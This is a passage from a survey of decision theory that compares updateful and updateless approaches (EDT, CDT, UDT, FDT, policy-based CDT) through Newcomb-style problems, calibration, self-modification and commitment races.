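One objection to following the original plan is that the agent knew less at the beginning of her life. People normally let a better-informed decision replace a worse-informed one, and the agent is better informed once she knows that the coin landed heads. Defenders of Meacham's view can answer that the plan already prescribed an act for heads, and that she endorsed it with that case in mind. She has since learned which part of the plan applies. A time-slice theorist can accept this and still deny that her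 old endorsement of the plan gives her a reason to follow it now.

### Advice, design and nature

Demski tries to resolve this impasse by asking what a decision problem is. He distinguishes three ways of thinking about decision theory. On the *advice* stance, it is advice for an agent who already has particular beliefs and desires. On the *design* stance, it is a tool for choosing a procedure to put into an agent. On the *naturalist* stance, it is a description of the agents we find in the world.

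The advice stance treats a single decision point as the whole problem. An adviser needs to know what the agent currently believes, what she wants and which acts are open to her. In transparent Newcomb, once the adviser learns that the large box is full, the predictor no longer matters to her advice, and under both EDT and CDT the agent should take the small box too.

On the design stance, a decision problem is like the program that calls π, except that Demski's version passes the agent a complete set of beliefs and also returns a record of what happened. We can then run the program many times with the same agent and check whether the beliefs it passed to her were true.

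An adviser cannot make this check. Demski thinks the check matters because some famous problems, such as the smoking lesion, fail it, and that a theory shouldn't be faulted for acting badly on false information.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion case, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them a fatal disease. Smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. The case has the same structure as the one about the parasite that makes people fond of cats. With the same numbers, half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. On the textbook account, EDT therefore recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking.

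Suppose we put an agent who follows CDT into the program. She smokes whether or not she has the lesion, so over many runs half of the smokers have it, although she was told that 80% would. If she knows that she follows CDT, she can't believe both that the statistics are right and that they apply to her. The statistics don't fit an agent who follows EDT either. She always abstains, so half of those who abstain have the lesion, rather than the 20% she was told to expect.

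Correcting the figures removes the disagreement. If the agent occasionally smokes or abstains at random, independently of the lesion, then half of the smokers and half of the abstainers have the lesion, so smoking is no longer evidence of it. EDT, CDT and the best policy all recommend smoking.

Without the random acts, EDT couldn't evaluate an option that the agent never takes. Demski considers this a real weakness. An EDT agent whose prior wrongly rules out a good act will never consider it. Similarly, an agent that learns from experience can end up avoiding an act because it has too little experience of it.

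The lesion might still influence the choice by changing what the agent wants without her noticing. EDT could then recommend abstaining even if she knew the true statistics. But the lesion would then help determine which procedure goes into the program, so the experiment would no longer compare the results of giving everyone the same procedure.

### Two kinds of calibration

Transparent Newcomb with an infallible predictor can look just as inconsistent, because the scenario can't occur for someone who would take both boxes on seeing them full. Demski still regards the problem as well defined, because the program can check what that person would do on seeing a full box. He therefore needs a test for well-defined problems that this one passes and the smoking lesion fails.

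Let P be the probabilities of the various ways a run could go with a particular agent in the program. The problem is *observation-calibrated* for her if, whenever it consults her at an observation o, it gives her the beliefs

P(· | o).

It is *subjective-state-calibrated* if it gives her the beliefs

P(· | the program consults her at o).

In most problems these are the same, because the program consults the agent about an observation only when she makes it. They differ when a predictor asks what she would do after an observation that hasn't occurred.

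In counterfactual mugging, the program consults the agent at "asked" whichever way the coin lands, so the probability of heads given that it has consulted her is ½. The probability rises to 1 given that Omega really has asked her.

If we require observation calibration, the agent may be certain of heads. Her beliefs are then sound, so we can't excuse her refusal by saying that the program misinformed her. By refusing, she averages $0, while an agent who pays averages $45. Judged by average results, EDT and CDT both fail a fair test that an updateless theory passes.

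Subjective-state calibration excludes that version of the problem, because it requires the agent to allow for the possibility that the coin landed tails and Omega is only imagining her. She is then in the same position as an agent who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation. As long as she cares about what the real agent gets, EDT and CDT both recommend paying, which is what the best policy prescribes.

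Demski prefers observation calibration because it allows more problems. Subjective-state calibration rules out a predictor who imagines an agent convinced that she sees a full box, because every imagined agent has to know that she may be imagined. It also makes an agent's beliefs depend on what a predictor imagines even when the imagining affects nothing else. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, a shopkeeper offers the agent a sandwich, and if it lands tails, Omega imagines the same offer and does nothing with the result. Omega's imagining changes neither the value of any policy nor the beliefs that observation calibration requires. But under subjective-state calibration, an agent facing the shopkeeper has to give some probability to being imagined by Omega.

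Subjective-state calibration also needs a rule for self-locating belief, because the program may consult the agent more than once in a run. Demski sees the lack of such a requirement as an advantage of observation calibration. He adds that nearly every subjective-state-calibrated problem can be redescribed, in a larger space of possibilities, as an observation-calibrated one. The reverse conversion seems to require restrictions on predictors, but he is open to the two conditions being equally general.

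A defender of EDT or CDT can use the smoking lesion against Demski here. After tails, Omega imagines an agent who is wrongly certain that the coin landed heads. If false statistics about the lesion excuse a theory's bad advice, false certainty about the coin might excuse it too. Demski would have to answer that the imagined agent's beliefs don't need to be accurate, because she is only a means of finding out what the real agent would do. The preference for observation calibration therefore depends partly on a view about whether imagined agents need accurate beliefs.

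Even on that view, the argument assumes that average performance on a problem is the right measure of a procedure. MacAskill could accept everything about calibration and still say that it describes good procedures, which he distinguishes from right acts. Demski's argument about the design stance also leaves the designer with a burden, because an updateless agent needs a prior as well as her present beliefs.

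### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski uses the naturalist stance to argue against treating acts and policies as unrelated questions. The parts of an organism usually work together to suit how it lives. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent's decisions usually fit together in the same way, so good advice to one part of an agent shouldn't set it against the others.

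On one precise definition, the agent's decisions conflict if some other policy would be better from every decision point that the program calls.

Suppose Omega plays a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, it asks the agent for $10, and it gives her $100 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $90 every time, and one who always refuses gains nothing. An agent who follows CDT refuses after both heads and tails, because whether she gets the $100 is already fixed when Omega asks. An agent who follows EDT also refuses if she regards her choice on one side as no evidence about what she would do on the other. Yet however the coin lands, either agent would prefer a policy of paying on both sides.

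This test doesn't show that refusing to pay in the original mugging is a mistake. The agent who has seen heads loses $10 by paying, and the program consults no one who is certain of tails and could argue for securing the $100. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse if she cares only about what happens in the world she actually lives in, since for her, asking how the coin lands is partly asking what matters.

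Demski sketches a theory that allows this. It groups the possible worlds by what the agent might turn out to care about and rejects any policy that another policy improves on in every group. If all the worlds are in a single group, the agent chooses by her prior, like an updateless agent, but she is free to be fully updateful if each world has its own group. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. But the sketch gives up part of what observation calibration seemed to establish, because two well-designed agents can disagree about whether to pay Omega without either making a mistake.

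### Agents who do not know themselves

Lewis rejected the demand for calibration decades before Demski made it. In 1981 he responded to the tickle defence, which assumes that agents know their own inclinations. He granted that cases like the smoking lesion can't arise for someone who is fully rational, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Someone can have coherent beliefs and clear options and still not know what motivates her. If she believes the statistics about the lesion and asks whether to smoke, telling her that she couldn't be in this situation if she understood herself better doesn't answer her question.

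This is hard to reject from the advice stance, because most people who need advice about a decision know their own minds imperfectly, and a theory that gave them no guidance would be of little use. It is easier to reject from the design stance, since nobody designs an agent to be ignorant of itself. Lewis and Demski assume the theory is for different users.

Demski concedes that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that their beliefs will become calibrated. He would give up the requirement only if a theory of how agents learn replaced it. Even an agent who can't introspect can keep track of what she does. The smoker who follows CDT will eventually notice that she always smokes, and then she has no reason to think that the next cigarette is evidence about her brain.

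## Choosing whole policies and what it costs

An agent who wants to carry out the best policy can also give up updating. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she does what she would have wanted to commit herself to before she learned anything. An updating agent can make many of the same choices if she has suitable self-locating beliefs, such as a suspicion that she is a simulation. A UDT agent doesn't need that suspicion, but she does need a prior that she can trust for the rest of her life.

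### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Under Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, an agent who has observed o picks the action a with the highest value of

E[u | π(o) = a].

The expectation uses the prior. The agent supposes that her policy assigns a to o, but not that o has occurred. So in counterfactual mugging she pays, even though she has seen the coin land heads.

UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, picks the whole policy with the highest value of

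E[u | π]

and then does whatever that policy prescribes for o. (Unlike the policy-evidential version of EDT, it does not condition on the history.)

Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail when two of an agent's decisions have to match. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. It knows these rules on both turns.

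The best policy is to press green both times, but UDT 1.0 evaluates one press at a time. Let q be the agent's probability that it presses red on the other turn, and suppose it doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about the other one. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars in expectation and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. An agent that expects to press red, and does so on both turns, predicts its own behavior correctly but gets $5 instead of $10.

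The agent falls into this trap only because it knows which turn it is on. If the experimenter didn't tell it, a single entry in its policy would determine both presses. UDT 1.0 would then compare $10 with $5 and choose green.

UDT 1.1 avoids the problem by comparing all four policies, but with two actions available at each observation, every added observation doubles the number of policies. An agent with thirty possible observations has more than a billion. Demski and colleagues think nobody could build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in one huge calculation. Real agents have to do some new thinking when they meet a situation, which is closer to UDT 1.0.

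### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Before a predictor makes its forecast, an agent who follows CDT would like to become someone who takes one box. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to change itself in this way. They say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it is never motivated to remove it from its later self.

In their model, a self-modifying action overwrites some entries of the agent's policy. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

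The proof that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, under which a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two have the same expected utility. The assumption would fail in a world that rewarded agents for rewriting their own code.

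Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want a theorem that respects the *Vingean principle*, under which an agent may be unable to predict what its later self will do and must trust it for more general reasons.

UDT 1.0 allows such trust, but the proof needs an assumption that rules out the two-button trap. This assumption, *policy coordination*, requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action it prescribes must also look at least as good as the agent's own action at the same observation. The agent stuck on red violates this, because pressing green twice is better overall but a single press of green looks worse. It would also want to modify itself, because pressing green and forcing itself to press green on its other turn is worth $10,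 whereas pressing red is worth at most $5.

Under the assumptions of fairness and coordination, an agent following UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

A more elaborate proof has the agent reason about how it will decide. It makes these assumptions:

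- A self-modifying action changes one other entry of the policy and cannot force further modifications.
- Such an action is worth the same as its harmless double would be if the policy already contained the new entry.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
- It expects its best choice at the other observation, judged alone, to be part of the best pair of choices as well.
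- It values "I will do whatever is best there" at least as highly as it would value the best specific action.

The proof compares modifying the other entry with leaving it alone. Modifying it can't yield more than the best pair of choices. The agent expects its later self to choose its half of that pair anyway, so it gains nothing by modifying the entry.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this nearly violates the Vingean principle. They also consider the limits on self-modification severe, and they describe all the results as sketches.

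Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the agent is content by the standard of its own prior. An agent with a foolish prior could satisfy every assumption of the proof and still not want to correct that prior.

### What functional and policy-based theories hold fixed

An agent considering a different policy must also decide what else would change. UDT as written above uses conditional probabilities, so anything correlated with the policy under the prior changes with it. Functional decision theory (FDT) and policy-based CDT instead use Pearl's *do* operator, but they apply it to different variables.

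An agent who follows FDT picks the action a with the highest value of

E[u | do(FDT(P, G, o) = a)].

Here P stands for her probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, o) is a variable in her model that represents the output of her own decision function when she observes o. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines changes in everything that computes the function or accurately represents it, and holds the rest fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* calls their relation to the function *subjunctive dependence*. For example, two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

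Her observation tells her which output to vary, but she doesn't condition on it. In transparent Newcomb, when she sees a full box and considers taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which she would probably have seen an empty box. Taking both therefore looks worse, so she leaves the small box.

A mathematical function has only one output for each input, so all but one of her options require her to suppose something logically false. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, objects that anything follows from a contradiction, so one could "prove" that a rejected action has any payoff at all. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be false. They regard the problem as technical, but they have no general method for drawing the graph, and they call finding one perhaps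 the largest open problem for their theory.

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based CDT, avoids logical suppositions by treating the policy as the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as an AI system's original source code. The agent imagines a change in that object and traces the change's ordinary causal effects, including later copies and forecasts.

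| Theory | What the agent varies | What varies with it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | one entry of the policy (1.0) or all of it (1.1) | anything correlated with it under the prior | only what is independent of it under the prior |
| FDT | the output of the decision function | whatever computes or represents that function | everything else, including mere correlates |
| Policy-based CDT | the earliest physical form of the policy | the effects of that object | everything else, including whatever produced the object |

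FDT and policy-based CDT both make the choice that the best policy prescribes in all four test problems, as long as the forecasts depend on the policy in the way each theory requires. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast varies with what the agent changes, so she takes one box. In XOR blackmail, whether the letter arrives varies with what she changes but whether she has termites doesn't, so she refuses to pay.

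Policy-based CDT needs an extra rule to pay in counterfactual mugging. In Barnett's version, the agent pays $5 or receives $1,000,000 depending on a coin flip, and a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 if she ignores how the coin landed. But she could evaluate whole policies and still condition on how the coin landed, and then she would refuse to pay. Barnett therefore adds a rule that she must not condition on anything that happens between when her policy comes into existence and when she acts. She needs the same rule to leave the small box in transparent Newcomb.

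The two theories disagree about whether some copies cooperate. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. That written algorithm is both agents' policy, so under either theory they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. According to Barnett, each agent's policy begins with its own student's design, so each agent holds the other's choice fixed and defects. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 1 each instead of 2. Under FDT they still cooperate, because they compute the same function.

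People who agree on physical causation can still disagree about when a policy begins. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has a copy of an AI system's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 each unless the system pays her $100, and she will release it only if she is confident that the system will pay. Before she decides, the system can alter itself so that it never pays.

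Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system choosing policies by their physical effects would not alter itself to refuse the blackmail, because it can no longer influence the researcher's copy of its code. If the chance of the virus is p, altering itself costs an average of $150p and staying as it is costs $100p. Barnett answers that the system's policy is the original code, from which the researcher's copy was made, so a policy of refusing does prevent the blackmail.

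Both FDT and policy-based CDT, in the forms given here, vary one decision at a time, so they can fall into the two-button trap. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form of FDT that compares whole policies. Barnett doesn't go that far, because an agent may not have followed the best policy in the past. Suppose a gym membership is worth $550 and costs $600, or $500 for anyone who preregistered last year. The best policy is to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Someone who can't remember whether she preregistered, and thinks there is only a 20% chance she did, would lose $30 on average by joining. If she chose a whole policy and assumed she had always followed it, she would join anyway. She could avoid this by allowing for her own lapses when she compares policies, but then her prior has to include how often she lapses.

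### Robots that do not know what they like

An agent who conditions on her policy but keeps her prior probabilities makes the right choice in all four test problems. But the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning can still matter when an agent chooses policies. Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes such a case, which he designed to avoid the false statistics that spoil the original smoking lesion.

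A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind enjoys smoking and values it at 10, while the other considers it a waste of money and values it at −1. A hunter has the serial numbers of all the robots that enjoy smoking and destroys those robots whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A robot uses its own utility function to make choices, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to that function or its workings, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does.

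Suppose the robots follow EDT, apart from occasional random acts. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of being on the hunter's list, so each of them would rather abstain. If they all abstained, the rare random smoker would be no more likely than anyone else to be on the list, so the smoke-lovers would want to smoke.

One reader calculated that this settles with about 1.5% of smoke-lovers smoking when 1% of other robots smoke at random. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with about 50% for one that abstains, so a smoke-lover values both options at about −50. Nearly all the smoke-lovers miss out on a pleasure worth 10, though abstaining protects none of them. Under CDT, a smoke-lover estimates its chance of destruction at 50% whatever it does, so it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and it smokes.

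Ignoring observations when choosing a policy doesn't help the robots that follow EDT, because they haven't observed anything. The misleading correlation is already in their prior, so a policy of smoking is as much bad news as the act of smoking. In XOR blackmail, the correlation appears only after the letter arrives.

Another reader replied with a case that counts against CDT. In this version, smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter will destroy it and −90 if not, because it would then survive and suffer a terrible illness. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other robots never have a reason to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows EDT infers from its smoking that it is on the list, so it smokes and gets 10. One that follows CDT values smoking at ½ × 10 − ½ × 90 = −40 and abstains, although the hunter will certainly destroy it.

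A third reader defended the abstaining robot as acting sensibly given its beliefs. The reader who proposed the case blamed how the robots calculate. Each robot values outcomes by the utility function it actually has, but weights them by the chance that it has the other one. If it used each utility function only when it has that function, its act would give it no information.

Demski agrees that the robots are badly designed, though he thinks the flaw is realistic. He also says the lesson may depend on how one models their ignorance. The case is therefore weak evidence for CDT, but it shows that someone who chooses policies by the prior must still decide whether to condition on a policy or intervene on it.

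### Which beliefs come first

Whether paying Omega is the best policy depends on the prior, which descriptions of decision problems seldom include. Demski and colleagues complicate the problem by giving Omega's coin an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and having Omega show the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts.

Suppose ten practice tosses all land heads. The chance that the next toss lands heads is then 11/12. Whether the agent should use this figure depends on what Omega does after tails. If Omega considers what she would do after seeing the same ten heads, paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, a loss of about $0.83, so the best policy is to refuse. If Omega instead averages what she would do over all the practice results she might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the results, as if the coin were fair.

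An updateless agent can learn from evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. For example, it takes an umbrella if it hears a forecast of rain. In any problem that meets the conditions for choice and policy to agree, it will do what an updating agent would do.

That still leaves open which beliefs the agent should start from. Meacham's cohesive theory uses the beliefs that an agent ought to have with no evidence. Barnett objects that these are hard to specify without being arbitrary, and that in Newcomb's problem the agent needs to reason from an earlier time rather than from less evidence. Barnett's policy-based CDT therefore uses her present beliefs, except for what she has learned about events since her policy came into existence. If the coin landed before anyone wrote the agent's program, Meacham's theory gives her a reason to ignore the result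 and Barnett's does not, so the two can differ on whether she should pay Omega.

### Facts that only need calculating

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $10 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and pays $100 if the digit is even to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may give each possibility a probability of one half, in which case a policy of paying earns her $45 on average.

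But the digit could not have been different. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent whose prior obeyed it would already be certain of the digit, and if the digit is odd, she would refuse. To get the same answer as with the coin, she would have to start from what she believed before she calculated the digit, and it isn't clear how much other mathematics those beliefs should include.

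Demski and colleagues call the early beliefs of such an agent "terrible". They work with *logical induction*, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. These probabilities can be almost anything at the start, so it makes little sense to ask what the agent would have committed to then.

It is also unclear what would count as an observation, because a person who thinks for longer may change her mind without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with a full list of the agent's current beliefs. But a sentence that states the whole list is much longer than any sentence the agent has given a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version of logical induction to deal with this. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier worked out a form of UDT for agents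 of this kind, but Demski and colleagues call it "not a very good one", and it led to no theorem about self-modification.

### Mistakes that evidence cannot correct

An updating agent with a poor prior can improve as evidence comes in. An updateless agent may keep paying for the same mistake. Suppose that in some possible world a powerful being gives $1,000 to any agent that would throw away $100 in a world without such a being. If t is the prior probability of the being's world, a policy of throwing the money away is worth

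1,000t − 100(1 − t),

which is positive when t is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

If an agent's designers carelessly set t at 10%, the agent will throw away $100 even after seeing proof that no such being exists in its world. Its policy already accounts for the possibility of seeing this proof, so seeing it changes nothing. An agent with the same prior that updated on the proof would keep the money. If t should have been 1%, the policy has an expected loss of $89.

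Wyeth makes a similar objection in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, describing an updateless agent as willing to accept a loss in this universe for a hypothetical benefit in another. He thinks we should build agents that update at least until they are smarter and know more than we do, even if someone finds a satisfactory theory of uncertainty about calculations. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, he suggests that requiring consistency can, at the extremes, conflict with learning. The results on self-modification make this more worrying, because a consistent agent has no motive to replace a misleading prior.

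### Commitments that collide

A bad prior can do more harm when several agents choose policies against one another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 0 if they both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 1.

A driver who always waits to see what her opponent is doing, and then makes the best reply, will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will go straight, and she will get −1. She might do better to commit herself to going straight. If she thinks her opponent will foresee this and swerve with probability y, the commitment is worth

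y − 5(1 − y) = 6y − 5,

which is more than −1 when y is above 2/3. At y = 0.9 it is worth 0.4. If each driver starts out 90% sure that the other will give way, both commit themselves and both get −5. Each has chosen the best policy by her own prior, but their priors disagree about who will swerve.

Such drivers have a reason to commit early. A driver who thinks about her opponent may learn that he is going to go straight, and if she lets this affect her choice, she loses her leverage. Defenders of updateless theories correctly reply that information can't hurt an updateless agent, since she can learn what her opponent will do and still follow her policy. But she must decide in advance which information her actions will depend on, using whatever beliefs she has at the time.

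A less rigid policy can discourage bullies. Suppose a driver offers to swerve if her opponent will too, but goes straight 20% of the time against anyone who refuses. An opponent who always goes straight then averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he would do better to accept her offer and get 0. Against such an opponent she averages −1.8, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving. The policy also works only if the drivers agree on what is fair. If he thinks he is entitled to more than 0, he may regard her resistance as bullying and punish it.

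### Updating on some things and not others

Many theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing. For instance, an agent could update on the results of its calculations but not on what it sees. It would still pay Omega when a coin lands heads, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But it would refuse to pay when the bet is on the digit of pi, and so give up a policy worth $45 according to its earlier beliefs. If bets of that kind are rare, the loss may be small. However, the same problem could arise often when agents that reason about one another bargain, because each agent's conclusion about what the other will do is the result of a calculation.

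An intermediate theory also needs a rule for deciding what to update on. If the agent uses all its information to choose that rule, others can exploit how its choice depends on the information, and it loses the benefit of commitment. If it chooses the rule without that information, it again relies on its prior. No rule seems to work well for every prior, though some may work well for the priors that real agents are likely to have.

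Wyeth's advice amounts to choosing policies from a later starting point. An agent could update until it knew more than its designers, then choose whole policies from then on. It would pay Omega if the coin was tossed after that point, but not if it had already learned the result by then.
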